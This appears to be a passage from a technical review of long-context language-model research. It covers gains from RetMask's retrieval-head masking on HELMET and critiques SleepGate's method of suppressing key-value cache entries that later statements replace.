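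They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Its score on reordering passages by relevance rose from 13.73 to 18.16, and its score on writing answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25. Its score on simple recall was already 95 and hardly changed. The training requests averaged 64 tokens, so the gain did not require long training texts.

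Part of the gain doesn't depend on retrieval heads. When the researchers switched off the same number of other heads to produce the worse answers, Llama improved to 47.19, about a third of the full gain. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62 with RetMask and to 45.86 when the researchers chose the heads at random, but RetMask did better than random masking at the four shorter lengths. The two Olmo 3 models gained about half a point each at 64,000 tokens, the longest text they accept.

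Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best when a few heads do most of the copying, because switching them off then makes the answers clearly worse. Four models are little evidence for this pattern, and one model's retrieval scores aren't comparable with the others'. A more direct result comes from Llama, where the average retrieval score of the heads they had switched off rose by 0.051 after training, while that of other heads rose by only 0.001.

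The study did not examine updated values separately. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best copying heads had little in common with the heads that favoured the latest of several assignments. Training that strengthens copying may therefore not change how often the model answers with an old value, and may even make a head copy an old value more strongly.

### Removing replaced values

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes removing entries from this store once a later statement replaces them. The method, SleepGate, compares entries to detect when a new one concerns the same thing as an older one. A small network then gives each entry a retention score $r$ between 0 and 1, which determines whether the model keeps the entry, merges it with similar ones or deletes it.

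The experiment kept every entry but added a bias of $5 \ln r$ to each one's attention score when the model processed the text a second time, where $r$ is the entry's retention score. This multiplies the entry's weight by $r^5$ before rescaling. A retention score of 0.5 cuts the weight to about 3 percent of its original value, and a score of 0.01 cuts it to almost nothing.

Xie tested this on a four-layer model with 793,000 parameters, trained from scratch on artificial sequences in which one key receives several values. Accuracy on the latest value was 99.5 percent with 5 values and 97.0 percent with 10, but fell to 73.5 percent with 15 and 16.5 percent with 30. With 30 values, the model gave an old value in 62 percent of the tests. Xie suggests that many old values with tiny weights may together outweigh the current one. This is unlikely if their retention scores are near 0.01, because even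 29 such entries would have almost no weight. Xie's other explanation, that the network can't tell so many similar entries apart and so fails to suppress the old ones, fits better.

None of the five comparison methods, which included an ordinary model that kept everything, scored above about 18 percent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of forgetting, because SleepGate also led when the key had only one value and there was nothing to forget, scoring 82.5 percent to the ordinary model's 8.0 percent. Much of its lead must therefore come from something else, probably the extra training on retrieval that only SleepGate received. A fair test would start with an ordinary model that can already report a single value.

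Actually deleting the keys and values at "gluten-free" would raise two further problems. Later tokens may already have copied information from that word, and those copies would remain. And if the user asked which diet they had originally wanted, the model could no longer read it from the original statement.
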